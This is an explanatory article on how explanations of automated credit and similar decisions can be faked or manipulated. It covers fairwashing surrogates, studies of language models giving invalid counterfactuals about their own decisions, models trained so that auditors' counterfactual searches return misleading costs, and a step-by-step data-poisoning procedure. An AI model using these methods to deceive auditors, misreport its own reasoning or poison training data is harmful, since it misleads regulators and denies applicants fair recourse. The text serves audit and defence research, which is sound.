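Every discriminatory model has at least one incoherent pair. Without one, changing the discriminatory features would never change a decision, and the model would be legitimate. Someone who tried every possible record would find a pair, but real models accept far too many possible records to try them all. Finding a pair proves that a hidden feature mattered, but a limited search can miss every pair, so finding none doesn't show that the model is legitimate.

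The definition uses only the decisions, so a pair is evidence of discrimination but not of lying. An honest lender that told Bea her age affected the decision would produce the same pair. Proving the lie also requires Bea's letter, which gives debt as the only reason.

To see how hard pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan used a German data set of 1,000 bank customers with 24 features each. They trained 30 small neural networks to separate good credit risks from bad ones, and treated employment, sex/status, age and being a foreigner as discriminatory features. They then took 50 customers the networks had not seen, gave each one the discriminatory features of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates, assuming each test is independent.

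| Features replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one | Pairs needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan present the numbers in the last column as those for 99% confidence, and they swap the values for employment and age. Detection therefore takes about a third fewer pairs than they report. It was easier still when they gave customers random values for one of the four features. This changed 8.09% of decisions, so 55 pairs are enough. However, a provider might recognise these artificial customers, and it can also limit how many queries it answers.

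One refused applicant can't test 107 pairs, but a regulator or a consumer group could. The standard deviation across networks for replacing all four features was 3.13 percentage points, so some networks would be much easier to catch than others. Nobody designed these networks to discriminate, and a model that relied heavily on age would produce more incoherent pairs than they did.

### What changes with counterfactuals

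Le Merrer and Trédan treat an explanation as a general rule, under which a stated condition always leads to the decision. A counterfactual is the narrower claim that one particular changed record would succeed, which the applicant can test by submitting that record. On a website that lets people try different figures, the test takes a minute, but a loan applicant may have to repay a debt and reapply months later. If the lender refuses again, it can blame an updated model or some other change in the applicant's record.

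The lender doesn't need to lie to Bea. It can tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 6,000 euros, a true counterfactual that leaves out the feature that mattered, as Bob's did when he refused Alice a loan. This also removes the contradiction between the letters, because Ana's approval is compatible with what the lender told Bea. Ana and Bea would have to compare their full records to discover that age mattered.

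If the lender refused everyone over 60 regardless of their finances, every valid counterfactual would change Bea's age. The lender would have to admit the age rule or send her something false. Reapplying is therefore a good test for the crudest discrimination but a poor one for a rule like the one Bea faced.

A provider that takes counterfactuals from a pruned tree may also send false ones by accident, because the algorithm invents the decisions on the branches the applicant did not take. For example, a person refused entry to a club for wearing a disguise might be told that they could get in without it. In the real tree, the club then checks for pink socks and may still refuse them.

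*XAudit* (2022) proves that an auditor who receives honest counterfactuals can find out with a single query whether a linear model is sensitive to a particular feature. If the search uses straight-line distance and can change any feature, the nearest approved record changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has no weight. The test fails if the provider stops the search from changing that feature or explains a different model.

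### Explaining the whole model with a fairer one

Most research on fairwashing concerns explanations of a whole model. An auditor asks a company how its model works, and the company supplies a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of people for whom the two models give the same decision. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for surrogates that have high fidelity but look fairer than the real model.

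A surrogate can have high fidelity and still greatly understate the gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 250 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 40 of the refused women and otherwise agrees with the model has a fidelity of 96% but halves the gap. If it approves 80 of them, the gap disappears and fidelity is still 92%.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a company could match an unfair model with a fairer surrogate. Using real data on income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit card default, they fitted surrogates to the model's decisions about a group of complainants, while capping how unfair the surrogates could be. Logistic regression surrogates less than half as unfair as the real model still matched more than 92% of its decisions for income, 96% for marketing,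 81% for reoffending and 90% for default.

Such a surrogate generally had similar fidelity and apparent fairness for people it was not fitted to, and it generally still worked after the company updated its model. In one test on the income data, a surrogate fitted to a neural network matched 95% of that network's decisions and 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other types of model. An auditor who checked only fidelity would therefore miss most fairwashing.

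Checking where the surrogate is wrong is more useful. In the example above, all 40 errors favour women. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, built a detector that compares the pattern of errors between groups, using only the two models' decisions about the complainants. The patterns differed significantly more for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones. In a simulation, a company that knew about the detector tried to evade it, but its surrogates still showed gaps of more than 10%.

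Even an honest surrogate makes an unfair model look fairer. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share $T$ of the people the real model approves and a share $F$ of those it refuses. The gap in its approval rates is then

$$\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}=(T-F)\,\Delta_{\text{model}}$$

With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, a 16-point gap in the model appears as a 12.8-point gap in the surrogate, so an auditor can't infer bad intent merely because the surrogate looks fairer.

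A single surrogate has to explain the decisions for everyone, so it contradicts some of them. The company in the example refused the 40 women even though its own explanation implies that it should have approved them. The public relations attack avoids this problem by inventing a new model for each person.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A provider can give a false counterfactual without being dishonest. For example, it can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide a case and then state what would have changed its decision. The model may generate that answer without testing it.

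Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such answers from seven language models. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers collected each model's decisions on every combination of features, so they knew the nearest real counterfactual for each case.

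When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models gave valid answers in the income task 97.14% of the time on average, but many answers were useless. For example, when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, so validity in the income task fell to 36.30%. Even then, they found the nearest counterfactual only 14.9% of the time across all three tasks.

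Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 picked the nearest of four records correctly in all 1,000 trials. Inconsistency does not explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of the invalid answers from one model, Llama 3.3, stayed invalid under every wording. In 30 of the reasoning texts that a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, the researchers found that it treated the decision as some other system's and did not try to predict its own. Instructing it to predict its own decision raised the share of valid answers on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

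In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between performance and general ability, but their task of locating a numerical threshold is harder than swapping "terrible" for "great" in a review. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different for current ones.

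Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the decision less often, so the explanations looked better but were less accurate. A lender that used a language model to write its letters could catch edits that don't change the decision by running each changed record through the model again before sending the advice, but the applicant usually can't run this check.

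### Whether people notice

People often trust a misleading explanation when it leaves out the features they object to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations made of if-then rules, all with fidelities above 97%.

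| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means earlier time in jail and missed court dates, the two features the students most wanted the model to use. Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

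People are also worse at noticing indirect bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognise an unfair model when it used a protected attribute directly, but had no significant effect when the bias came through a proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected one. A provider whose letters mention a proxy for sex, but not sex itself, can therefore expect few complaints.

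Larger experiments on other tasks also found that deception works. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines before and after reading AI-generated explanations, and the deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, fooled people in a 200-person experiment by altering which words a text classifier appeared to rely on. Software could detect even minor alterations with more than 80% accuracy, but only with enough knowledge of the subject.

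There is less evidence on counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier study in which people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong, and counterfactuals did not improve their knowledge of the subject. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) simulated hiring with biased AI recommendations, with and without counterfactuals. Their participants made the hiring decisions, so the experiment does not test whether a rejected applicant would recognise a misleading letter.

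## Small input changes and models trained to exploit them

Two applicants with nearly identical records can receive very different counterfactual explanations, even from an honest provider with an ordinary model. A model owner can exploit this weakness by training a model so that a standard search, run correctly, returns misleading advice.

### Advice that stops working

The cheapest recourse raises an applicant's score only to the approval threshold. In the constructed loan example, an applicant who is 1.0 point short can close the gap by repaying about 3,333 euros of debt. If their savings fall by 50 euros in the meantime, they lose 0.01 points and the lender refuses them again.

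Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that advice requiring the least effort from an applicant always fails for some people whose records are very slightly worse. The proof relies on assumptions that most recourse methods share: larger changes take more effort, anyone who can make a change can also make part of it, and the features influence one another in a standard way or not at all. If the advice also worked for everyone with a very slightly worse record, the applicant could do slightly less than it demands and still succeed, so it would not be the advice requiring the least effort.

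They also generated recourse for logistic regression models and neural networks on five data sets about credit, income and reoffending, then used an attack algorithm to find the smallest change to each record that would make the advice fail. Changes of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough. Ages in the Adult data have a standard deviation of 13.6 years, so for age alone these changes range from about 50 days down to seven minutes.

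A lender can protect applicants by building in a margin. For a linear model that approves everyone with $w\cdot x\ge b$, the cheapest advice that survives any change of size up to $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary cheapest advice for a stricter model:

$$w\cdot x\;\ge\; b+\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. This simple form assumes the features do not influence one another. In the loan example, for the advice to still work after a 500-euro fall in savings, the applicant must gain another 0.1 points. The applicant must therefore repay 3,667 euros, and the cost rises from 2.22 to 2.44.

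That margin requires more effort from the applicant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want lenders to share the burden by training models that rely more on features people can change and behave almost linearly around each person's record. In their tests, these models gave many more people recourse with a margin. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five data sets and did not fall on the others.

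Applicants can recover from some setbacks more easily than others. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, treat the features an applicant is trying to change separately from those the applicant is leaving alone. An applicant who has to borrow another 500 euros while paying off debt can recover by repaying 500 euros more. But an applicant who has to leave their phone company after 20 months loses 1.0 point on a feature that the letter never mentioned, and repaying 3,333 euros is no longer enough. If the feature is outside anyone's control, such as inflation, the applicant may be unable to recover.

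To find out how often ordinary advice happens to withstand bad luck, the researchers listed plausible misfortunes for five data sets, such as saving 10% less than planned. They ran one search that ignored these misfortunes and one that allowed for them, then counted how often the two gave nearly the same answer. With random forests and both sorts of misfortune, the answers matched for 54% of cases in housing data, 27% in credit data and none in income data. When a misfortune occurred, advice from the search that ignored it could become much harder to follow, or impossible. The researchers chose the sizes of the misfortunes by judgement, so the percentages are only rough guides.

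These results about chance changes also apply to deliberate tampering. Anyone who can edit a record can make an applicant's recourse fail with a change too small to attract attention.

### Advice that jumps

Advice can also differ sharply between two similar people who apply on the same day. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) imagine two rejected loan applicants with similar finances. One needs a slightly higher monthly income, while the other needs a much larger increase and other changes. They consider this a breach of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly.

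They measure instability by adding random noise to a record and calculating how far its counterfactual moves on average. For a linear model with $d$ features, straight-line distance and independent noise with a variance of 1 in each feature, the expected squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x'_{\mathrm{cf}}\rVert^2=d-1$$

where $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ and $x'_{\mathrm{cf}}$ are the counterfactuals before and after the noise. The nearest counterfactual lies straight across the model's boundary from the record. Noise can push the record in $d$ independent directions, and all but one of them run along the boundary and carry the counterfactual with them.

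The formula behind what Artelt and colleagues call a curse of dimensionality makes linear models look less stable than they are, because it compares two applicants' counterfactuals rather than the changes recommended to them. Noise shifts a record and its counterfactual equally in every direction but one, so the recommended changes differ only in that direction. The expected squared difference between those changes is 1, regardless of the number of features.

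Their experiments used data on wines, breast tumours and handwritten digits. They compared the closest counterfactuals with "plausible" ones, which must lie where real examples of the desired class are common. Plausible counterfactuals moved less in every test, but the benefit varied widely. For a softmax regression model, the median movement fell from 10.16 to 1.87 on the wine data but only from 53.71 to 48.78 on the digits. None of these data sets involves recourse, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that advice restricted to regions where real examples are common can require more effort than necessary.

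No method can remove such jumps for every model. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove this for explanations that give each person a single list of numbers, one per feature. They ask for two properties:

- The explanation provides recourse. If the person can reach a satisfactory result by changing their record by at most a distance $\delta$, the explanation $\varphi(x)$ points towards such a result. Formally, $\varphi(x)=\alpha(y-x)$ for some $\alpha>0$ and some satisfactory record $y$ within reach.
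- The explanation is robust, meaning that $\varphi$ is continuous. A tiny change in the record never makes the explanation jump.

Under mild conditions, their theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change. For every such goal, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties.

A lender with a gap in its loan terms shows why. Suppose it approves loans of up to 12 months or at least 36 months and refuses everything in between, and that applicants can change their requested term by up to 15 months. Someone who asks for 20 months can get approved only by shortening the loan, and someone who asks for 28 months only by lengthening it, because in each case the other cutoff is 16 months away. The advice therefore has to switch from "shorter" to "longer" somewhere between 20 and 28 months. If it switched without a jump, it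 would pass through zero and tell someone to change nothing, even though a different term would get them approved.

The theorem covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the changed record and the real one is a list of numbers. It also covers four widely used attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. A counterfactual search that finds the nearest valid answer always provides recourse, so for some models its advice must change abruptly when the input changes slightly. SmoothGrad avoids these abrupt changes but, as a result, fails to provide recourse for some models.

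Fokkema and colleagues demonstrate the second kind of failure with the example of a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, all the attribution methods they tried produced a flat map. Following it would not have increased the contrast, but darkening the background would have.

The theorem does not show that every model has this problem. If the goal is approval and people may change any feature, the nearest counterfactual never jumps for a linear model. The same holds for any continuous model whose approved records form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two approved records is also approved. Few models in practical use would meet this condition. The lender with the gap does not, because it approves 12 months and 36 months but refuses 24.

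The lender can also avoid this problem by sending several options. If it tells everyone in the gap about both the 12-month and the 36-month loan, the list changes smoothly from one applicant to the next. This is another reason to use the flipsets that Ustun and colleagues recommend.

### When the cost jumps as well

For the lender with the gap, the advice jumps but its cost does not. An applicant who asks for 23.9 months must shorten the loan by 11.9 months, and one who asks for 24.1 must lengthen it by 11.9. This holds more generally. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from a record to its nearest valid counterfactual. Then for any two records

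$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le d(x,x')$$

because the first applicant could always turn their record into the second applicant's and then follow the second applicant's advice. The argument requires that the search may change every feature on which the two differ. If it may, and two nearly identical applicants still receive advice at very different costs, the search must have missed a cheaper answer for one of them.

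Many searches miss answers that require smaller changes. The method of Wachter and colleagues starts at the applicant's record and calculates how a tiny change in each feature would affect the quantity it is meant to minimise. It takes a small step in the direction that reduces this quantity, then repeats the calculation from there until no small step helps. The point where it stops is a local minimum, better than everything immediately around it but possibly much worse than an answer further away. Slack and colleagues call such methods hill-climbing.

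Suppose the lender in the constructed example replaces its linear model with one that treats savings as before but debt differently. For an applicant who owes 9,000 euros, the score stays flat as debt falls to 8,900 euros, then rises so steeply that reducing debt to 8,500 euros is enough for approval.

| Where the search starts | Effect of a slightly smaller debt | Final advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
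| The real record, with 9,000 euros of debt | None | Save 5,000 euros more | 2.5 |
| A record with 8,850 euros of debt | The score rises steeply | Owe 8,500 euros | 0.33 |

Both answers are valid for the real applicant, and the costs in the table are measured from the real record. Starting the search 150 euros away from that record cuts the cost of the advice to less than a seventh.

Search algorithms often miss nearby counterfactuals even when nobody has trained the model to cause this. Virgolin and Fracaros compared five algorithms, none of which guarantees finding the nearest counterfactual. A genetic version of DiCE always found a valid counterfactual, but it was usually substantially further away than the one their own algorithm found. Nelder-Mead, a classic step-by-step method, succeeded in at most 14% of cases with random forests, although the counterfactuals it did find were close.

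### Training a model to mislead the search

Slack and colleagues trained models to create such situations deliberately. Their imagined model owner wants to offer easy recourse to a favoured group, such as men, while convincing an auditor that men and women face equal costs. The auditor runs a standard search on the real records. The owner runs the same search, but first adds a small, secret change $\delta$ to the records of favoured applicants. (This $\delta$ is a list of changes, one per feature, not the maximum distance in the theorem above.)

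The owner can start the search at the shifted record and then express the result as changes to the real one, without falsifying anyone's file. The model approves the final record either way, so the advice is valid. In the paper's illustration, the shift changes a man's age by half a year, up or down.

The training combines five aims:

1. On the real records, the average cost of recourse should be about the same for both groups.
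2. After the secret change, recourse should be much cheaper for the favoured group.
3. The secret change should be small.
4. The model should still predict accurately.
5. The model should approve the favoured group's shifted records, or come close, so that a search starting there ends nearby.

The owner pursues these aims in two stages. The first stage adjusts the secret change and the model's weights $\theta$ together, using only the aims that do not require a counterfactual search:

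$$\min_{\delta,\,\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}}\bigl[(f(x+\delta)-1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}}\bigl[d(x,x+\delta)\bigr]$$

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises the model for failing to approve the shifted records, and the third keeps the shift small. As before, $D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}$ contains the rejected people outside the protected group, and $D^{-}_{\mathrm{pr}}$ contains those inside it.

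The second stage fixes $\delta$ and adjusts only the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}}\bigl[d(x,A_\theta(x+\delta))\bigr]+\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{pr}}}\bigl[d(x,A_\theta(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^{-}_{\mathrm{np}}}\bigl[d(x,A_\theta(x))\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

Here $A_\theta(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search returns for $x$ when the model has weights $\theta$. The middle term keeps the change needed for recourse small when the search starts from the shifted records, and the last term is the square of the recourse gap that the auditor will measure. A further constraint requires the favoured group to need a smaller change after the shift than the protected group needs without it.

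To improve the weights in the second stage, the owner has to know how a slight change in each weight would move the returned counterfactual. But the counterfactual comes from a search that may take a thousand steps. Tracing each weight's effect through every step would be laborious and would require access to the internal workings of each search program.

Implicit differentiation avoids this by looking only at where the search ends. Call the quantity that the search minimises $G$. At a local minimum, the slope of $G$ with respect to the counterfactual $x'$ is zero. If a weight changes slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the slope is zero again. The owner can calculate that movement from the curvature of $G$ around the minimum and from how the weight tilts the slope there:

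$$\frac{\partial A_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x'^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial\theta\,\partial x'}$$

The formula does not include the search path, so the owner can treat the search program as a black box. The result is approximate if the search stops before reaching a minimum. The matrix to invert has one row per feature, so inverting it is manageable for tabular records with up to about a hundred features.

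### What the trained models did

Slack and colleagues ran their main experiments on two data sets, using neural networks with four layers of 200 units. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and the model predicts whether a place has violent crime. Low predicted risk is the favourable outcome, and places where more than half the residents are black form the protected group. German Credit describes people, with women as the protected group and low credit risk as the favourable outcome.

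The researchers trained a separate model against each of four hill-climbing searches. The first was Wachter and colleagues' method, which used MAD-weighted distance. The second was a "sparse" variant that measures distance by adding the absolute changes to their squares. The third, the prototype method, also pulls the counterfactual towards the nearest real example that the model approves. The fourth, DiCE, searches for several different counterfactuals at once, and the researchers kept the nearest of the four it produced.

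On Communities and Crime, the manipulation worked best against Wachter's search. An auditor would have found similar average recourse costs for the protected group (35.68) and the favoured group (35.31). The secret change cut the favoured group's average to 1.76, about a twentieth of that. The manipulated model was 80.9% accurate, against 81.2% for an unmodified network, so an accuracy check would not have raised suspicion.

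| Search | Unmodified model (protected / favoured) | Manipulated model (protected / favoured) | Favoured group after the secret change | Accuracy of manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 22.70 / 19.11 | 35.68 / 35.31 | 1.76 | 80.9% |
| Sparse | 30.75 / 27.33 | 54.16 / 52.05 | 22.59 | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 23.05 / 19.21 | 22.35 / 22.65 | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 36.31 / 11.90 | 49.62 / 42.63 | 9.57 | 81.1% |

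With Wachter's search, the manipulated model had a smaller recourse gap than the unmodified model (0.37 instead of 3.59), but its advice required larger changes from both groups, by 57% for the protected group and 85% for the favoured one. An auditor who looked only at the recourse gap would still prefer the manipulated model.

Some of the reductions in recourse cost are also smaller when measured against the unmodified model. Slack and colleagues instead measure success against the manipulated model's own inflated costs. Compared with the unmodified model, the favoured group's cost fell to about an eleventh with Wachter's search and by more than half with prototypes, but by only 20% with DiCE and 17% with the sparse search. In those last two cases, the manipulation helped the favoured group little, and most of the effect came from making the official advice worse.

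The remaining gap for DiCE is 6.99, far below the unmodified model's 24.41, but it might still fail an audit, depending on the auditor's threshold for fairness.

The published results do not show how difficult recourse would be for the protected group after the same secret change. If the change makes recourse easy for everyone, the discrimination comes from the owner's decision to apply it to only one group. The results also omit how much the averages vary between training runs.

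For Wachter's search on Communities and Crime, the secret change totalled 0.80 standard deviations across all 99 features, so a typical feature barely changed. With some searches, the change was harder to hide on German Credit. For the sparse search, it totalled 2.50 standard deviations across only seven features, or about 0.36 per feature. For age, that would be around four years, which an applicant reading the file would probably notice.

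The manipulation also had less effect on German Credit with Wachter's search, where the change reduced the favoured group's average cost from 5.08 to 3.16. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to the number of features, since more features give the owner more ways to shape the model. The attack worked even with a large number of records. On the Adult data, which has about 33,000, the secret change lowered the favoured group's cost with DiCE from 18.26 to 8.56.

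A check for unrealistic advice would not have exposed the owner either. The researchers tested whether each counterfactual was an outlier among real examples with favourable outcomes. The secret change led to easier counterfactuals, which were also more realistic than those the auditor's search found.

The Communities and Crime results show how far a search can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how easily a person could act on the advice. The search could alter all 99 demographic and economic features of a place, many of which no local government could change.

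### Defences that the researchers tried

The attack depends on where the search begins, so Slack and colleagues tried other starting points. They trained new manipulated models against each version of the search and measured how many times easier the secret change made recourse for the favoured group. The table gives their results for Communities and Crime, with the accuracy of the manipulated model in brackets. A figure below 1 means the secret change made recourse harder.

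| Start of the search | Wachter | Sparse | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 20.1 (80.9%) | 2.3 (77.9%) | 2.7 (79.2%) |
| The average approved record | 16.9 (81.4%) | 1.15 (80.0%) | 0.74 (81.3%) |
| A random point | about 4 (80.2%) | 7.4 (79.6%) | 1.1 (80.7%) |
| The record plus random noise | 1.2 (75.3%) | 1.04 (79.9%) | 0.82 (80.2%) |

Adding noise worked best overall and almost cancelled the attack on Wachter's search. A random start was unreliable and made the attack on the sparse search more effective.

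Accuracy fell to 75.3% in the manipulated model trained against the noisy search. Slack and colleagues describe this fall as a drawback of adding noise, but it affects the attacker, since an honest lender can add noise to its search without changing its model. With the other two searches, the manipulated models lost no accuracy compared with those trained against the ordinary start.

The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature, which moves the starting point about 79 standard deviations in total across 99 features. A different disadvantage for honest lenders is that the same applicant could then receive different advice on each run. A provider could also exploit this by rerunning the search until it gets a convenient answer.

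Another defence limits the features that the search may change. The researchers removed ten features at a time at random until 59 of the 99 remained, and trained new models at each stage. The attack became steadily less effective, and accuracy changed little. However, applicants lose possible routes to approval, and a dishonest provider gains an excuse to lock features.

Smaller models were also harder to manipulate. Cutting the network to a quarter of its parameters made the attack much less effective, but reduced accuracy from 80% to 72%. The experiment did not test whether a network of the same size trained without the attack would lose as much accuracy. If it would, using a smaller model as a defense would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

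In all these experiments, the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a model trained against one search would also deceive another, and whether the attack works on decision trees and other models that are not neural networks.

### Why an exact search should expose the attack

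The cost of 1.76 is the distance from the favoured group's real records, not from the shifted ones. The cheap counterfactuals were therefore close to the real records all along, and the auditor's search missed them because it began in the wrong place. An exact search, which guarantees the nearest valid counterfactual, cannot miss them. If $x^*$ is the answer that it returns for the real record $x$, then

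$$d(x,x^*)\;\le\;d\bigl(x,A(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

For the favoured group, an exact search with the same distance function would therefore give an average distance of at most 1.76, compared with 35.31 from the auditor's search. The owner could not restore the deception by training the model differently, because with an exact search a secret change can reduce the distance to recourse by no more than the size of the change. A large reduction would therefore require a large change to the record.

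An auditor would then know the true cost of recourse for the favoured group. Whether a gap appears would depend on the protected group's true cost, which Slack and colleagues did not measure. That cost might also be far below the 35.68 that the hill-climbing search reported.

The argument fails if the secret change is to a feature that the exact search is not allowed to change. Suppose a model grants easy recourse to men when their recorded age is raised by half a year, and the auditor's search holds age fixed because nobody can change it. No search from the real record could find that easy recourse. An auditor looking for manipulation should therefore let the search change every feature.

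Slack and colleagues call for explanations with guarantees of this kind but did not test an exact search. It would be easier to run an ordinary search from several starting points and keep the lowest-cost answer, but this offers no guarantee. When they gave DiCE random starts and kept the nearest of four answers, the auditor would still have found an average cost of 42.3 for the favoured group, compared with 12.3 after the secret change.

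The experiment manipulated how large a change the recourse required, and none of the five training aims concerned which features the advice mentioned. A lender that wanted to steer applicants towards its phone company would need another aim, such as a penalty whenever the counterfactual changed debt or savings. Implicit differentiation might help with that too, because it shows how each feature of the counterfactual responds to the model's weights. But Slack and colleagues did not try to make a model recommend specific irrelevant changes, so their results do not show how well that would work.

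## Poisoning the training data to make recourse harder

In the attack described by Slack and colleagues, the model owner rewrites the training objective. Someone who can only add records to the training set has less power but can still make recourse harder, because the model learns from those records where to draw the boundary between approval and refusal. The owner then trains the model as usual, and the provider sends accurate explanations of it.

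Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, worked out how to choose such records. They give the hypothetical example of a loan applicant who would need to earn $500 more under the original model and $10,000 more under the poisoned one. None of the experiments measured costs in dollars.

### What counts as poison

Let $D$ be the original training set and $P$ the added records. $A_D(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search returns for person $x$ when the model has learned from $D$, and $\phi$ describes the rejected people whom the attacker targets. The added records are recourse poisoning if they raise the targets' average cost of recourse:

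$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\bigl[d(x,A_{D\cup P}(x))\bigr]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi}\bigl[d(x,A_{D}(x))\bigr]$$

A local attack targets one person, a subgroup attack targets a group such as rejected women, and a global attack targets everyone the model rejects.

Any increase in the average satisfies this definition, even a tiny one that leaves some of the targets better off. For a practical attack, Artelt and colleagues also want the added records to be few and realistic, to keep recourse about as hard as before for everyone else, and to preserve the model's accuracy. These aims conflict, because a boundary that moves far enough to hurt people usually misclassifies some of them too.

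### Why added records move the boundary

The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new person the label of the most similar person in the training data. Suppose there is only one feature, with a rejected person at 0 and an accepted person at 4. The boundary is halfway between them, at 2, so the rejected person has to move 2 units. If an attacker adds a rejected record at 2, the boundary shifts to 3, halfway between the new record and the accepted person, and the person at 0 now has to move 3 units.

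Artelt and colleagues prove that the attack works for any rejected person in the training data, provided that a single point on the boundary is closest to them. Without that condition, it can fail. If another accepted person were at −4, the person at 0 could move 2 units in that direction instead, and the false record at 2 would not increase the distance they have to move.

The attacker can keep adding false records. A second one at 3 moves the boundary to 3.5, and a third at 3.5 moves it to 3.75. The boundary never gets past 4, because the classifier still accepts the real person there. For any rejected person in the training data of a nearest-neighbour classifier, the boundary starts at least halfway to the nearest accepted person. It cannot move past that accepted person unless the attacker adds a false rejection with exactly the same features. Without such a record, false rejections can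 at most double the distance the rejected person must move to be accepted.

Poisoning also changes decisions. The original classifier accepts someone at 2.5, and the poisoned one rejects them.

The second theorem is about a global attack on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary with the widest possible empty strip around it. If a straight boundary can separate the training data perfectly, an attacker can increase the change every rejected person needs to be accepted by adding rejected records to the rejected side of the strip. This moves the boundary towards the accepted people. For example, if the nearest rejected record is at 0 and the nearest accepted record is at 4, adding a rejected record at 1 moves the boundary from 2 to 2.5. The existing model would already reject a record at 1, so the false label looks correct.

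In the theorem, the attacker fills that whole region with records. Artelt and colleagues expect that a small number would often be enough. But a few records could tilt the boundary instead of shifting it evenly, which would make recourse easier for some people.

### The attack step by step

For more complicated models, the attack uses the same idea and puts rejected records where the counterfactuals are. The attacker needs a sample of people like the targets, a way to query the model, and a program that finds counterfactuals, but no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The procedure is as follows:

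1. Find the nearest counterfactual for each target, to estimate how far that person is from approval.
2. Pick a target at random, favouring those close to the boundary.
3. Find three different counterfactuals for that target, all as close as possible.
4. Create new records at each counterfactual and further along the same line.
5. Label the new records as rejected, and repeat from step 2 until there are enough to add to the training set.

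If $x$ is the target's record and $x'$ a counterfactual, each new record is

$$z=x+\alpha\,(x'-x),\qquad \alpha\ge 1$$

In the constructed loan example, the applicant would get the loan by repaying 3,333 euros. The attacker invents a borrower who matches the applicant but owes 3,333 euros less with $\alpha=1$, or 4,000 euros less with $\alpha=1.2$. Credit data usually record whether a borrower repaid, so the attacker has to label both invented borrowers as having defaulted. A flexible model trained on enough such records may refuse the applicant even after they repay 4,000 euros.

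Artelt and colleagues worry about large models trained on public internet data, which nobody can check in detail. Lenders are less likely to train a credit model on such data, so a more plausible attacker would be a company that supplies them with repayment records.

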